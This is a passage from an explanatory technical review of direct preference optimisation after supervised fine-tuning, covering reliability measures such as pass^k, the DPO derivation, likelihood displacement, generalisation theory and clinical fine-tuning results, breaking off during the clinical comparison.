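# Direct preference optimisation after supervised fine-tuning: does it make models more reliable in a domain, and beyond the questions they were trained on?

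## What are supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and what would count as a gain in reliability?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse, so that the model favours the better answer more strongly than before. Teams that adapt a general model to a specialised field such as medicine usually apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good answers. Earlier preference methods first trained a separate "reward model" to score answers, then trained the language model to produce answers that scored highly. DPO skips the reward model, which makes preference training practical for small teams. Most of the evidence on SFT followed by DPO comes from open models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the results may not hold for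 the largest commercial systems.

Whether DPO makes a model more reliable depends on what "reliable" means. A more reliable model might answer more questions correctly, give the same answer each time it is asked the same question, or stay accurate on questions unlike those in its training data. A model can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others.

### One clinical question, two stages

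A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the question and the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get good advice one time and bad advice another. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 98%, has only a 13% chance of appearing word for word. Researchers so often face very small products that they work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

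In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a bladder infection, and her doctor asks whether to prescribe the antibiotic co-trimoxazole. For the SFT stage, a pharmacist writes an example answer, explaining that co-trimoxazole slows the breakdown of warfarin and raises the risk of bleeding, so the doctor should choose another antibiotic, such as nitrofurantoin if her kidneys work well enough. The pharmacist adds that if no alternative is suitable, the doctor should test her blood clotting within a few days. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token in that answer, given the tokens before it. From thousands of such examples, the model learns the content, format and tone of the answers, and it applies some of this to questions outside the training set.

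However, SFT shows the model only good answers, and its training objective treats every token alike. It gives the words in "test within a few days" no more weight than the choice between "doctor" and "physician", even though they matter more. After SFT, the model may still put a fair amount of probability on dangerous answers that resemble the pharmacist's.

Preference pairs address this directly. The team asks the fine-tuned model the warfarin question four times. Two of the answers are sound. A third denies that the drugs interact. The fourth describes the interaction correctly but tells the doctor to leave the clotting test until the next routine visit, a month away. The pharmacist marks the clearer of the two sound answers as chosen and the fourth answer as rejected. The question and these two answers form one preference pair. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to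 that of the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model.

Both answers in the pharmacist's pair are on-policy, meaning they were sampled from the model being trained. Many teams get their pairs elsewhere. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, built by the Allen Institute for AI and its university partners. For the versions that reason at length before answering, the team took each chosen answer from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and each rejected answer from a far smaller model in the same series, Qwen 3 0.6B. The team relied on the gap in ability between these two models, rather than on a judge comparing each pair, to determine which answer was better.

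In formal reasoning, a program can help judge which answers are better. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained models to translate problems into formal logic and submit them to Z3, a solver that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. They sampled attempts from a teacher model and checked each one. A chosen attempt had to reach the right answer and support it with a formal program that ran, reflected the problem and was not trivial. Rejected attempts included failures as well as right answers with weak formal support. A preference pair can therefore carry information about how a model reached its answer, which would be lost if attempts were marked only right or wrong.

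### Why fine-tuning usually comes first

Part of the reason is that an expert who compares sampled answers needs at least one good answer to choose. If the model produces a good answer with probability z, then K samples contain at least one with probability 1 − (1 − z)^K, a formula that Ganguly and colleagues apply to their teacher model. At z = 5%, four samples include a good answer for about 19% of questions. If SFT raises z to 50%, four samples include one for 94%. Using pairs from stronger outside models avoids this difficulty.

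OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) gives another reason to start with SFT. It recommends SFT on a subset of the preferred answers, followed by DPO on the resulting model. OpenAI argues that a model which already leans towards correct answers needs smaller changes to its parameters during DPO, which steadies training and guards against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to do well on others). This is plausible, but the guide offers no experiment to support it, and its own worked demonstration skips SFT.

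Olmo 3 follows the same order at a much larger scale. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on about 2.27 million SFT examples for two passes, then on 200,000 preference pairs for one. Reinforcement learning came next, where the model generates answers and is rewarded for those that pass a check or that a judge rates highly. About 34,000 of the 200,000 DPO prompts came from collections that the SFT stage had not used, so the two stages drew largely on the same kinds of question. Ettinger and colleagues started using preference pairs after finding that more SFT on the Qwen answers made their model worse.

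OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini go offline on 14 January 2027, along with every version that customers have fine-tuned from them. OpenAI's manual page, *Direct preference optimization*, still recommends SFT before DPO, but a team that wants to fine-tune for the first time in December 2026 has to work elsewhere, for instance with a model whose parameters are public.

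OpenAI's guide presents DPO as a tool for tone, style and other matters of taste, and advises against using it for completely new tasks. It also advises against using SFT to add entirely new knowledge. Its sample DPO pairs contrast a polite reply to a customer with a flippant one, whereas in medicine and formal logic the rejected answer is often false. Olmo 3 and Sequent-Prover both use DPO to improve correctness. If OpenAI is right that DPO mainly refines what a model can already do, the benefit should appear on questions the model already gets right some of the time, so a measure of reliability has to be able to detect improvement on those questions.

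### Accuracy and sameness across runs

Let p be the probability that a model answers a given question correctly on one attempt. Average accuracy per attempt is the mean of p over all the questions in a test. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) clearly explains two further measures, which use repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, which for a single question equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts are correct, which for a single question equals p^k. Ganguly and colleagues also define stability as pass^4 divided by pass@4, which is the share of questions the model answers correctly in all four attempts, among those it answers correctly at least once.

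Three invented models with the same average accuracy show how much the average leaves out.

| Invented model | Average accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time on every question | 80% | 99.8% | 41% | 41% |
| Always right on half the questions, right 60% of the time on the other half | 80% | 98.7% | 56% | 57% |
| Always right on 80% of the questions, always wrong on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

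All three serve a doctor who asks each question once equally well, but not a hospital that needs the same correct answer on every ward. Milletarì and Kundu point out that one has to calculate pass^k for each question and then average the results, because raising the average accuracy to the kth power generally gives a different number. Here, that shortcut would give 41% in every row. Real models behave more like the second row than the first. Before any further training, the 4-billion-parameter model in *Sequent-Prover* had an average accuracy of 85.6% and a pass^4 of 64.1%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every question, its pass^4 would have been 54%.

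The third row shows why consistency alone is a poor goal. That model is perfectly consistent, but it always gives the same wrong answers to a fifth of the questions. Stability misses this because a question the model never gets right is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. Stability can even rise when a model gets worse. If the model in the second row lost all ability to answer the harder half of its questions, its average accuracy would fall from 80% to 50%, but its stability would rise from 57% to 100%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a consistency score that has the same property by design. It averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, so a task the agent always fails gets the maximum score. They wanted to measure repeatability separately from accuracy, which is reasonable as long as accuracy is reported beside it. Of these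 measures, pass^k is the safest to use alone for a claim about reliability, since it rewards only answers that are both consistent and right.

Since pass^k falls as k grows, a pass^4 from one paper is not comparable with a pass^8 from another. Researchers must also estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. With C correct answers in N runs, the unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run is correct. For six correct answers out of eight, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power instead gives 32%, and this method overestimates on average. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, adds that the figure predicts new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the set-up stays fixed. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, changes the set-up. A lower temperature also makes most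 models give the same answer more often across runs, even without further training, so a comparison of SFT with DPO has to hold it constant.

The difference between pass@k and pass^k can be very large even in current models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results from 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. The model Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%, even when calculated with the shortcut that tends to overestimate it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average accuracy but second on pass^20. Ranking these models by average accuracy would therefore give the wrong order for work that needs the same result every time.

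Many papers nevertheless report only average accuracy, often from a single run, a practice that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) put 41 university-level data science questions to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 100 times each. On the hard questions about supervised learning and the medium ones about data visualisation, full successes and failures were almost equally common, so a single run gave little more information than a coin toss. A paper that runs an SFT model and a DPO model once each can still estimate the difference in their average accuracy if it has enough questions, but it cannot measure the steadiness of either model.

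### Sameness across rewordings

Repeated runs use the same wording, but different users may ask the same question in different words. A second doctor might write: "My patient is on warfarin. Is co-trimoxazole safe for her cystitis?" A model can answer the first wording correctly in every run and this one wrongly in every run, and pass^k on the first wording would not show the failure.

Rabanser and colleagues measured this separately. They had a model write five paraphrases of each task, then divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording, with a ceiling of 1. Most of the 15 commercial models they tested handled technical faults such as failed tool calls well, but sensitivity to rewording varied widely. The ratio is fairly lenient because it can miss inconsistent answers. If rewording makes a model get ten questions wrong that it had answered correctly, and ten right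 that it had answered incorrectly, the ratio is still 1. A stricter test would count a question as passed only when the model answers every wording of it correctly, which is pass^k with wordings in place of runs.

### Four distances from the training data

The measures above show how well a model does on a given set of questions, but not how far those questions are from the source questions, which are the ones that produced the preference pairs. In the running example, the nearest test is the warfarin question itself, which the model may answer correctly from memory alone. The next is a rewording of that question, which shows whether the model has learned the medical point or a string of words. A new question in the same domain, such as whether a patient on lithium may take ibuprofen, is further away because the facts differ, though the skill of spotting a dangerous interaction carries over.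 The furthest test is a question from another domain, such as contract law or counselling, where both the facts and the standards for a good answer change. Researchers call this last kind of difference a domain shift.

Most studies set aside a random part of their data before training and test on that. This tests only the third distance, new questions in the same domain, because the held-out part contains no deliberate rewordings of the source questions and comes from the same collection as the training data. Often the test questions are less new than they appear. In OpenAI's guide, a model expands ten customer-service questions into 500, and the 50 held back for testing are variations on seed questions that are in the training set. Ettinger and colleagues took more care, removing any training example that contained at least half of the eight-token sequences in a test question. This filter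 catches copied text but can miss a paraphrase that shares few of those sequences, in which case a test meant for new questions partly measures performance on rewordings.

Repeating runs on the same questions also does little to show whether a gain extends to others. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating all 400 attempts as independent evidence about the wider population of tasks gave a standard error of the average (its typical sampling error) of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure was 7.3 points, because the attempts covered only 20 tasks. More attempts give a more precise measure of how a model does on those tasks but leave most of the uncertainty about other tasks. A study needs many different questions to show whether a gain extends to new ones, and questions from another domain to show whether it extends there, with scores from before and after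 DPO in both domains.

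## How does DPO change a model that has already been fine-tuned?

SFT raises the probability of the example answers. If x is a question and y is the example answer to it, the SFT loss is the average over the training set of

−log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so other answers must lose ground overall, but nothing in the loss determines which ones. As Ren and Sutherland (2024) explain in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, training on one answer also slightly raises the probability of answers that resemble it. SFT on the pharmacist's advice about warfarin could therefore lift the near-copy that delays the clotting test by a month. DPO adds a direct push against that near-copy.

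### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model*, derived DPO from the older approach of training against a reward. Suppose a reward r(x, y) scores every answer. The older approach looks for the model π with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalises the trained model for moving away from the reference model, π_ref. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives. Beta (β) sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the model that maximises the objective would always give the top-scoring answer, even if that answer scored well only because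 of a flaw in the reward.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The solution gives each answer a weight, which is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. One extra point of reward multiplies the weight by about 2.7 when beta is 1, and by about 22,000 when beta is 0.1. Z(x) is the sum of the weights of all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real language model, because there are far too many possible answers to sum over.

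Rafailov and colleagues avoided the calculation by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which is positive if the answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model and negative if it has become less likely.

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the outcome of comparisons. It puts the probability that a judge picks answer y_w over answer y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show that the formula follows if the judge perceives each reward with some random noise of a particular shape. Both answers in a pair belong to the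 same question, so the unknown term β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and disappears on subtraction. With y_w as the chosen answer and y_l as the rejected one, the DPO loss for a pair is

−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Computing it takes only four probabilities, one for each answer under each of the two models.

### What one training step does

Each step moves the parameters in the direction

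β × σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) × (∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)),

where r̂_w and r̂_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and ∇ marks the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down. The factor in front of it, σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), decides how much each pair counts. At the start the trained model equals the reference model, all implicit rewards are zero, and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight climbs towards 1 for a pair whose rejected answer has the higher implicit reward, and sinks towards 0 once the chosen answer is well ahead. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

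"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. Suppose the fine-tuned model is ten times as likely to give the dangerous answer that the pharmacist rejected as the one the pharmacist chose, and DPO cuts this ratio to three. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, although the model is still three times as likely to give the dangerous answer.

With a small beta, the weight falls slowly. If the chosen answer keeps its reference probability and the rejected one drops to a thousandth of its own, the weight is still about one third at a beta of 0.1, but about one thousandth at a beta of 1. A 100-token answer drops that far if each token loses only about 7% of its probability. Small values of beta let the model move far from the reference partly because the weight stays large for so long.

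### Sharpening without new knowledge

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out where this process would end. Suppose the chosen answers to a question follow one distribution, π_w, the rejected answers follow another, π_l, and the team draws the two independently. The loss is then lowest when

π_DPO(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × [π_w(y | x)/π_l(y | x)]^(1/β).

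In an invented example, a question has three possible answers, and the fine-tuned model gives the right one half the time. In the preference pairs, the right answer appears twice as often among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones.

| Answer | Reference model | Among chosen | Among rejected | Ratio | After DPO, β = 1 | After DPO, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 60% | 30% | 2 | 76% | 89% |
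| Wrong | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 9% | 2% |
| Abstain | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 | 15% | 9% |
| *Right in four runs out of four* | *6%* | | | | *33%* | *63%* |

At a beta of 1, the three weights are 0.5 × 2 = 1, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. They add up to 1.32, so average accuracy rises from 50% to 1/1.32, or 76%. Halving beta squares the ratios before the multiplication, which raises average accuracy to 89%. The gain in pass^4 is far larger than the gain in average accuracy.

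The model needs no new knowledge for this, because the right answer was already its most common one and DPO only made it more common. Lowering the sampling temperature would also do this (halving it here would lift the right answer to 66%), but it favours the most common answer whether that answer is right or wrong. DPO uses the labels in the pairs, so it can make a common mistake less likely. The reference model's probabilities still limit the improvement. If the reference model gave the right answer 2% of the time and the wrong one 78%, the same pairs at a beta of 0.5 would lift the right answer only to 20%. An answer with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero. If the judges mislabelled the pairs often enough to reverse the ratios, DPO would make the wrong answer more consistent by the same arithmetic.

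Abstention falls from 20% to 9% because the right answer's share grows, even though abstention appears equally often among the chosen and rejected answers. A team that wants its model to keep abstaining when it is uncertain would have to make abstention the chosen answer more often than the rejected one in its preference pairs.

The formula describes a perfectly flexible model after unlimited training. Pan and colleagues note that practitioners often set beta between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula would give the right answer in the example a probability of 99.96%. Few real training runs come close to that, since most stop after a few passes over the data.

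### What the loss leaves open

In the table, every answer is chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, which determines all three probabilities. Real data usually has only one or a few pairs per question, and most possible answers appear in none of them. The DPO loss depends on the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's, so it can fall to zero without the chosen answer becoming likely.

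*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example in which DPO reaches its lowest loss while the chosen answer becomes less likely. A reference model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. In the only preference pair, the first answer is chosen and the second is rejected. A model with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero because the rejected answer's probability is zero. Yet the chosen answer's probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, and that of the third answer, which no judge has looked at, has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. SFT on the first answer would reach zero loss only at probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.

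Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a model minimises the DPO loss, so does any model that multiplies the probabilities of all the answers in the pairs by the same factor and spreads the remaining probability over other answers in any way. In the original problem, the penalty for leaving the reference model also constrained answers outside the pairs, but DPO evaluates that penalty only on the pairs, so it constrains only the answers in them.

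This freedom can help or harm, depending on the unlisted answers. Yin and colleagues argue that it can help when the chosen answer is only decent. For example, a program in the training data may run correctly but slowly, and the model may be able to write a faster one. When the chosen answer cannot be improved, as with a program that passes every test, moving probability to other answers has no benefit and may introduce errors.

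### Likelihood displacement

Real models do drift in this way. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this drift likelihood displacement. It occurs when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Earlier researchers had blamed long answers, large and varied training sets or limited model capacity when DPO made preferred answers less likely. Razin and colleagues removed the first two factors by training on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and using one-token answers. They gave each model one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO, and repeated this with ten different prompts. When they trained Llama-3-8B to favour "Yes" over "No", the average probability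 of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3% at its lowest, and much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to favour "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most.

Training a model with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" can also make "Yes" more likely relative to "No", because of how the model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as one list of numbers (a vector) and each token as another. It scores a token by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Part of the DPO update shifts the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose, for illustration, that each token's vector has two entries, one for strength of denial and one for plainness: "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). "No" minus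 "Never" is then (−1, 1), and shifting the text's vector by that amount changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. "No" gains two points on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains four points on "No". Another part of the update adjusts the token vectors and raises the score of "No" directly, so the outcome depends on which part is larger.

Razin and colleagues extended this analysis to longer answers with a score that measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. The pairs with the highest similarity contributed most to displacement. In one experiment, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out the most similar pairs largely prevented the drop. This finding is a problem for specialised fields, where the most instructive pairs often differ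 in one detail, as the pharmacist's two answers do.

Similarity is one of several proposed causes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups have pointed to it, though they measured it in different ways. Ren and Sutherland instead emphasise the "squeezing effect", which occurs when training pushes down an answer that was already unlikely. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training penalises the last. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores gives 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The top token gains ten points, mostly from the two tokens in between, because the penalised token had only one point to lose. If the chosen answer depends on one of those two tokens, that token's probability rises only if the upward push from training outweighs the squeezing effect.

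Ren and Sutherland's account predicts that the probability of chosen answers will fall further when the rejected answers come from people or other models, because the model being trained usually gives such answers a low probability. Answers sampled from the model itself start with higher probabilities, which weakens this squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland also found that the probability of chosen answers fell further when the model had gone through more SFT before DPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes the effect to the updates that lower the probability of rejected answers. It finds that the errors from these updates grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply.

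In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained a tiny network with four prompts and ten answers, two of which appeared in no preference pair. The probability of the chosen answers rose at first, then began to fall as that of the rejected answers neared zero, while the two answers outside the pairs gained probability. Yan and colleagues explain this with the slope of the loss, which is steeper for the rejected answer's probability than for the chosen answer's, by the ratio of the chosen probability to the rejected one. If the chosen answer has a probability of 10% and the rejected answer 0.1%, the slope is 100 times steeper for the rejected answer, so late in training DPO mostly suppresses bad answers and does little to support good ones.

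In larger models, the probability of the chosen answers can start falling early and keep falling. Yin and colleagues found that chosen answers lost probability under DPO in code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, even when SFT came first. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise text, 99.99% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass over the data lost more in the second. With a modified loss, only 10.91% did.

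A common remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen answers to the DPO loss. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the probability of the chosen answers largely held steady in training runs that included such a term, but there was no matching run without it, so the term may not be the only reason. Razin and colleagues found an SFT term less effective than filtering at preserving refusals.

Displacement lowers the probability of the preferred answer, but the model can remain reliable because the doctor needs a correct answer, not one exact wording. If the lost probability goes to other correct wordings, accuracy may even rise. The danger is greatest where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites several earlier studies in which DPO tended to worsen results in mathematics and reasoning. A team can detect harmful displacement by sampling answers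 and grading them. A falling loss or a growing lead over the rejected answers would look the same whether or not the displacement was harmful.

### Why the loss cannot predict answers to new questions

The DPO loss is a sum over the source questions, so training on the warfarin pair adds no term for the question of whether a patient on lithium may take ibuprofen. If the model stored a separate table of probabilities for each question, DPO would not change its lithium answers. Any change in those answers, good or bad, comes from parameters that the two questions share.

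Pan and colleagues prove that, if each answer's log-ratio can change independently, a training step does not change the probability of an answer that appears in no pair, however good that answer is. They conclude that the pairs must cover high-quality answers, which is sensible advice for collecting data. The theorem seems to leave even less room for transfer, but its assumption fails in a real network, where an update for one answer changes parameters that every other answer also uses. Even without shared parameters, probabilities must add up to 1, so the total probability of the unlisted answers has to change whenever the chosen answer's gain differs from the rejected answer's loss.

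Likelihood displacement is evidence against reading the theorem literally. Pan and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues in a closely related theorem, also show that under the same assumption an answer becomes more likely whenever it wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts. An answer that appears only as chosen wins all its comparisons, so it should become more likely at every step, but in practice many such answers become less likely. When Kim and colleagues tested this with one step on a single pair, the likelihood of the chosen answer rose, that of the rejected one fell and those of unrelated answers barely changed, as the theorem predicts. However, an unlisted answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. When they trained on many pairs at once, many chosen answers became less likely. They attribute part of this to updates for some answers affecting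 others with related meanings.

Ren and Sutherland describe the spillover between questions with a formula. After a small step on training question u, the change in the log-probabilities of the answers to another question o is approximately

−η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u).

G(u) is the push from the loss on the training question, and η is the step size. K(o, u) measures how similarly the two questions depend on the model's parameters, and A(o) converts the resulting change in scores into a change in log-probabilities. When K is large, the push carries over to the second question even if it is wrong for that question, and when K is close to zero it has almost no effect there. In a small demonstration with handwritten digits, training a network on images of a 4 also raised the probability that it would read a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same process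 may explain some false statements by fine-tuned language models, which can reuse a phrase or fact from the answer to one question when they answer another.

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, apply similar reasoning to preference pairs. In their simplest case, answers are one token long and only the model's last layer is trained. Each training pair then changes the chosen answer's lead over the rejected answer on a new question in proportion to the product of two numbers. The first is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two questions. The second is 2 if both questions have the same chosen and rejected answers, 0 if they have no answers in common, and −2 if the chosen and rejected answers are swapped.

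Suppose a team trains a model only on questions about whether drug combinations are safe, using pairs that always prefer "No" to "Yes". This should push the model towards "No" for lithium and ibuprofen, a combination that doctors usually avoid, but also for lithium and paracetamol, which is generally considered safe. The loss on the training pairs would look equally good whether the model had learned to recognise dangerous combinations or only to favour "No". To teach the model the difference, the team needs pairs in which "Yes" is the better answer, and a model whose representations separate safe combinations from dangerous ones.

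Im and Li also prove that, under certain conditions, DPO will with high probability correctly rank the answers to new questions from the same distribution as the training data. They warn that the similarities may mean little for a question the training set does not represent well. Their conditions include well-separated clusters of questions, with a fixed pair of answers for each cluster. The simplified bound on the error rate is 2KQ²e^(−Q^(1/4)/6), where K is the number of concepts and Q the number of examples in each cluster. Even for a single concept, this bound falls below 100% only with more than five billion examples per cluster. A tighter version exists, but the theory is more useful for its qualitative predictions. One of these held when Im and Li trained Llama-2-7B on statements about personality and opinion: the more concepts the pairs covered, the more slowly the model learned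 to favour the chosen answers, on both training and test questions. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) extends the approach to data in which some labels are wrong.

A model that ranks answers correctly may also still not give the right one. In this theory, a pair counts as correct if the chosen answer has become more likely relative to the rejected one since the start of DPO. That can happen on a new question even when the model gives most of the probability to a third answer.

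Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured how the two halves of the DPO update, the push towards chosen answers and the push against rejected ones, affect a model's answers to new prompts. They trained Pythia-2.8B with SFT and then DPO on general-purpose preference data, and recorded the finished model's answers to prompts outside the training set. They then used saved versions of the model to calculate whether each half of the update moved it towards or away from those final answers. On new prompts from the same collection as the training data, the push towards chosen answers contributed most of the movement towards the final answers. On prompts from another collection, it did so only early in training. Later, the push against rejected answers moved the model towards its final answers, while the push towards chosen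 answers moved it away. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late shift.

This suggests that rejected answers can shape a model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts in ways that SFT, which has no rejected answers, cannot. However, both collections consisted of general requests for help, so the shift in domain was mild compared with a move from medicine to contract law. Wang and colleagues also measured movement towards the finished model's answers but did not grade whether those answers were better.

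## Does DPO after fine-tuning improve results in specialised domains?

DPO after fine-tuning sometimes improves results in specialised domains, by amounts that vary widely. In the most detailed clinical comparison, DPO raised accuracy on open-ended exam questions by seven or eight percentage points over SFT. In statistics and car repair it added almost nothing to scores on the specialist questions, and in infertility care it made one of the model's five outputs much worse. The models in these studies had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. None of the teams in medicine, statistics and car repair tested more SFT in place of DPO, so part of any gain may come from longer training.

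### Five outcomes from four clinical tasks

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared three versions each of two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B: the original, the model after SFT, and the SFT model after DPO. They kept every training set below 5,000 examples, because a single hospital could rarely collect more.

In the simplest task, the model read descriptions of patients with white blood cells in their urine and decided whether each patient also had symptoms of a urinary tract infection. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and three physicians edited them. The right diagnosis was the chosen answer and the wrong one was the rejected answer.

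For triage, Savage and colleagues used real messages from patients at Stanford clinics, 1,300 of them for training. The model had to decide whether each message was urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. The team scored these two decisions separately, so the four tasks give five outcomes. A physician co-author labelled all the messages. DPO used his labels as the chosen answers and the opposite labels as the rejected ones.

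The clinical reasoning task used questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, rewritten so that the model had to produce an answer instead of picking an option. Each preference pair used the official answer as the chosen response and a random wrong option from the original question as the rejected one. At least two physicians marked each response to the 410 test questions, and they agreed 97.2% of the time.

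In the last task, the model summarised synthetic hospital discharge notes in two or three sentences. GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries and Llama 2 7B, a weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' summaries from 1 to 5.

The table gives all the results. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. Savage and colleagues tested five outcomes, so they counted a difference as significant only if its P value was below 0.01.

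| Outcome | Model | Original | SFT | DPO | P, SFT against original | P, DPO against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection (F1) | Llama 3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | <0.001 | 0.55 |
| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | <0.001 | >0.99 |
| Clinical reasoning (accuracy) | Llama 3 | 7% | 28% | 36% | <0.001 | 0.003 |
| | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% | <0.001 | 0.004 |
| Summaries (1 to 5) | Llama 3 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 0.005 | <0.001 |
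| | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 | 0.04 | <0.001 |
| Triage: who replies (F1) | Llama 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.15 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 | >0.99 | <0.001 |
| Triage: urgency (F1) | Llama 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.53 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.05 | >0.99 |

One cell has two values because the abstract gives 0.52 and the main text gives 0.58. The lower figure seems more likely because the test showed no sign of a difference from the original model's 0.49, and 0.58 is also Llama 3's score on the same task. DPO therefore probably raised Mistral's score by 0.14, but the gain could be 0.08.

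DPO was significantly better than SFT in seven of the ten comparisons and made no significant difference in the other three. On clinical reasoning, DPO helped Llama 3 answer about 33 more of the 410 questions correctly and Mistral about 29 more, but both models still got most of the questions wrong.

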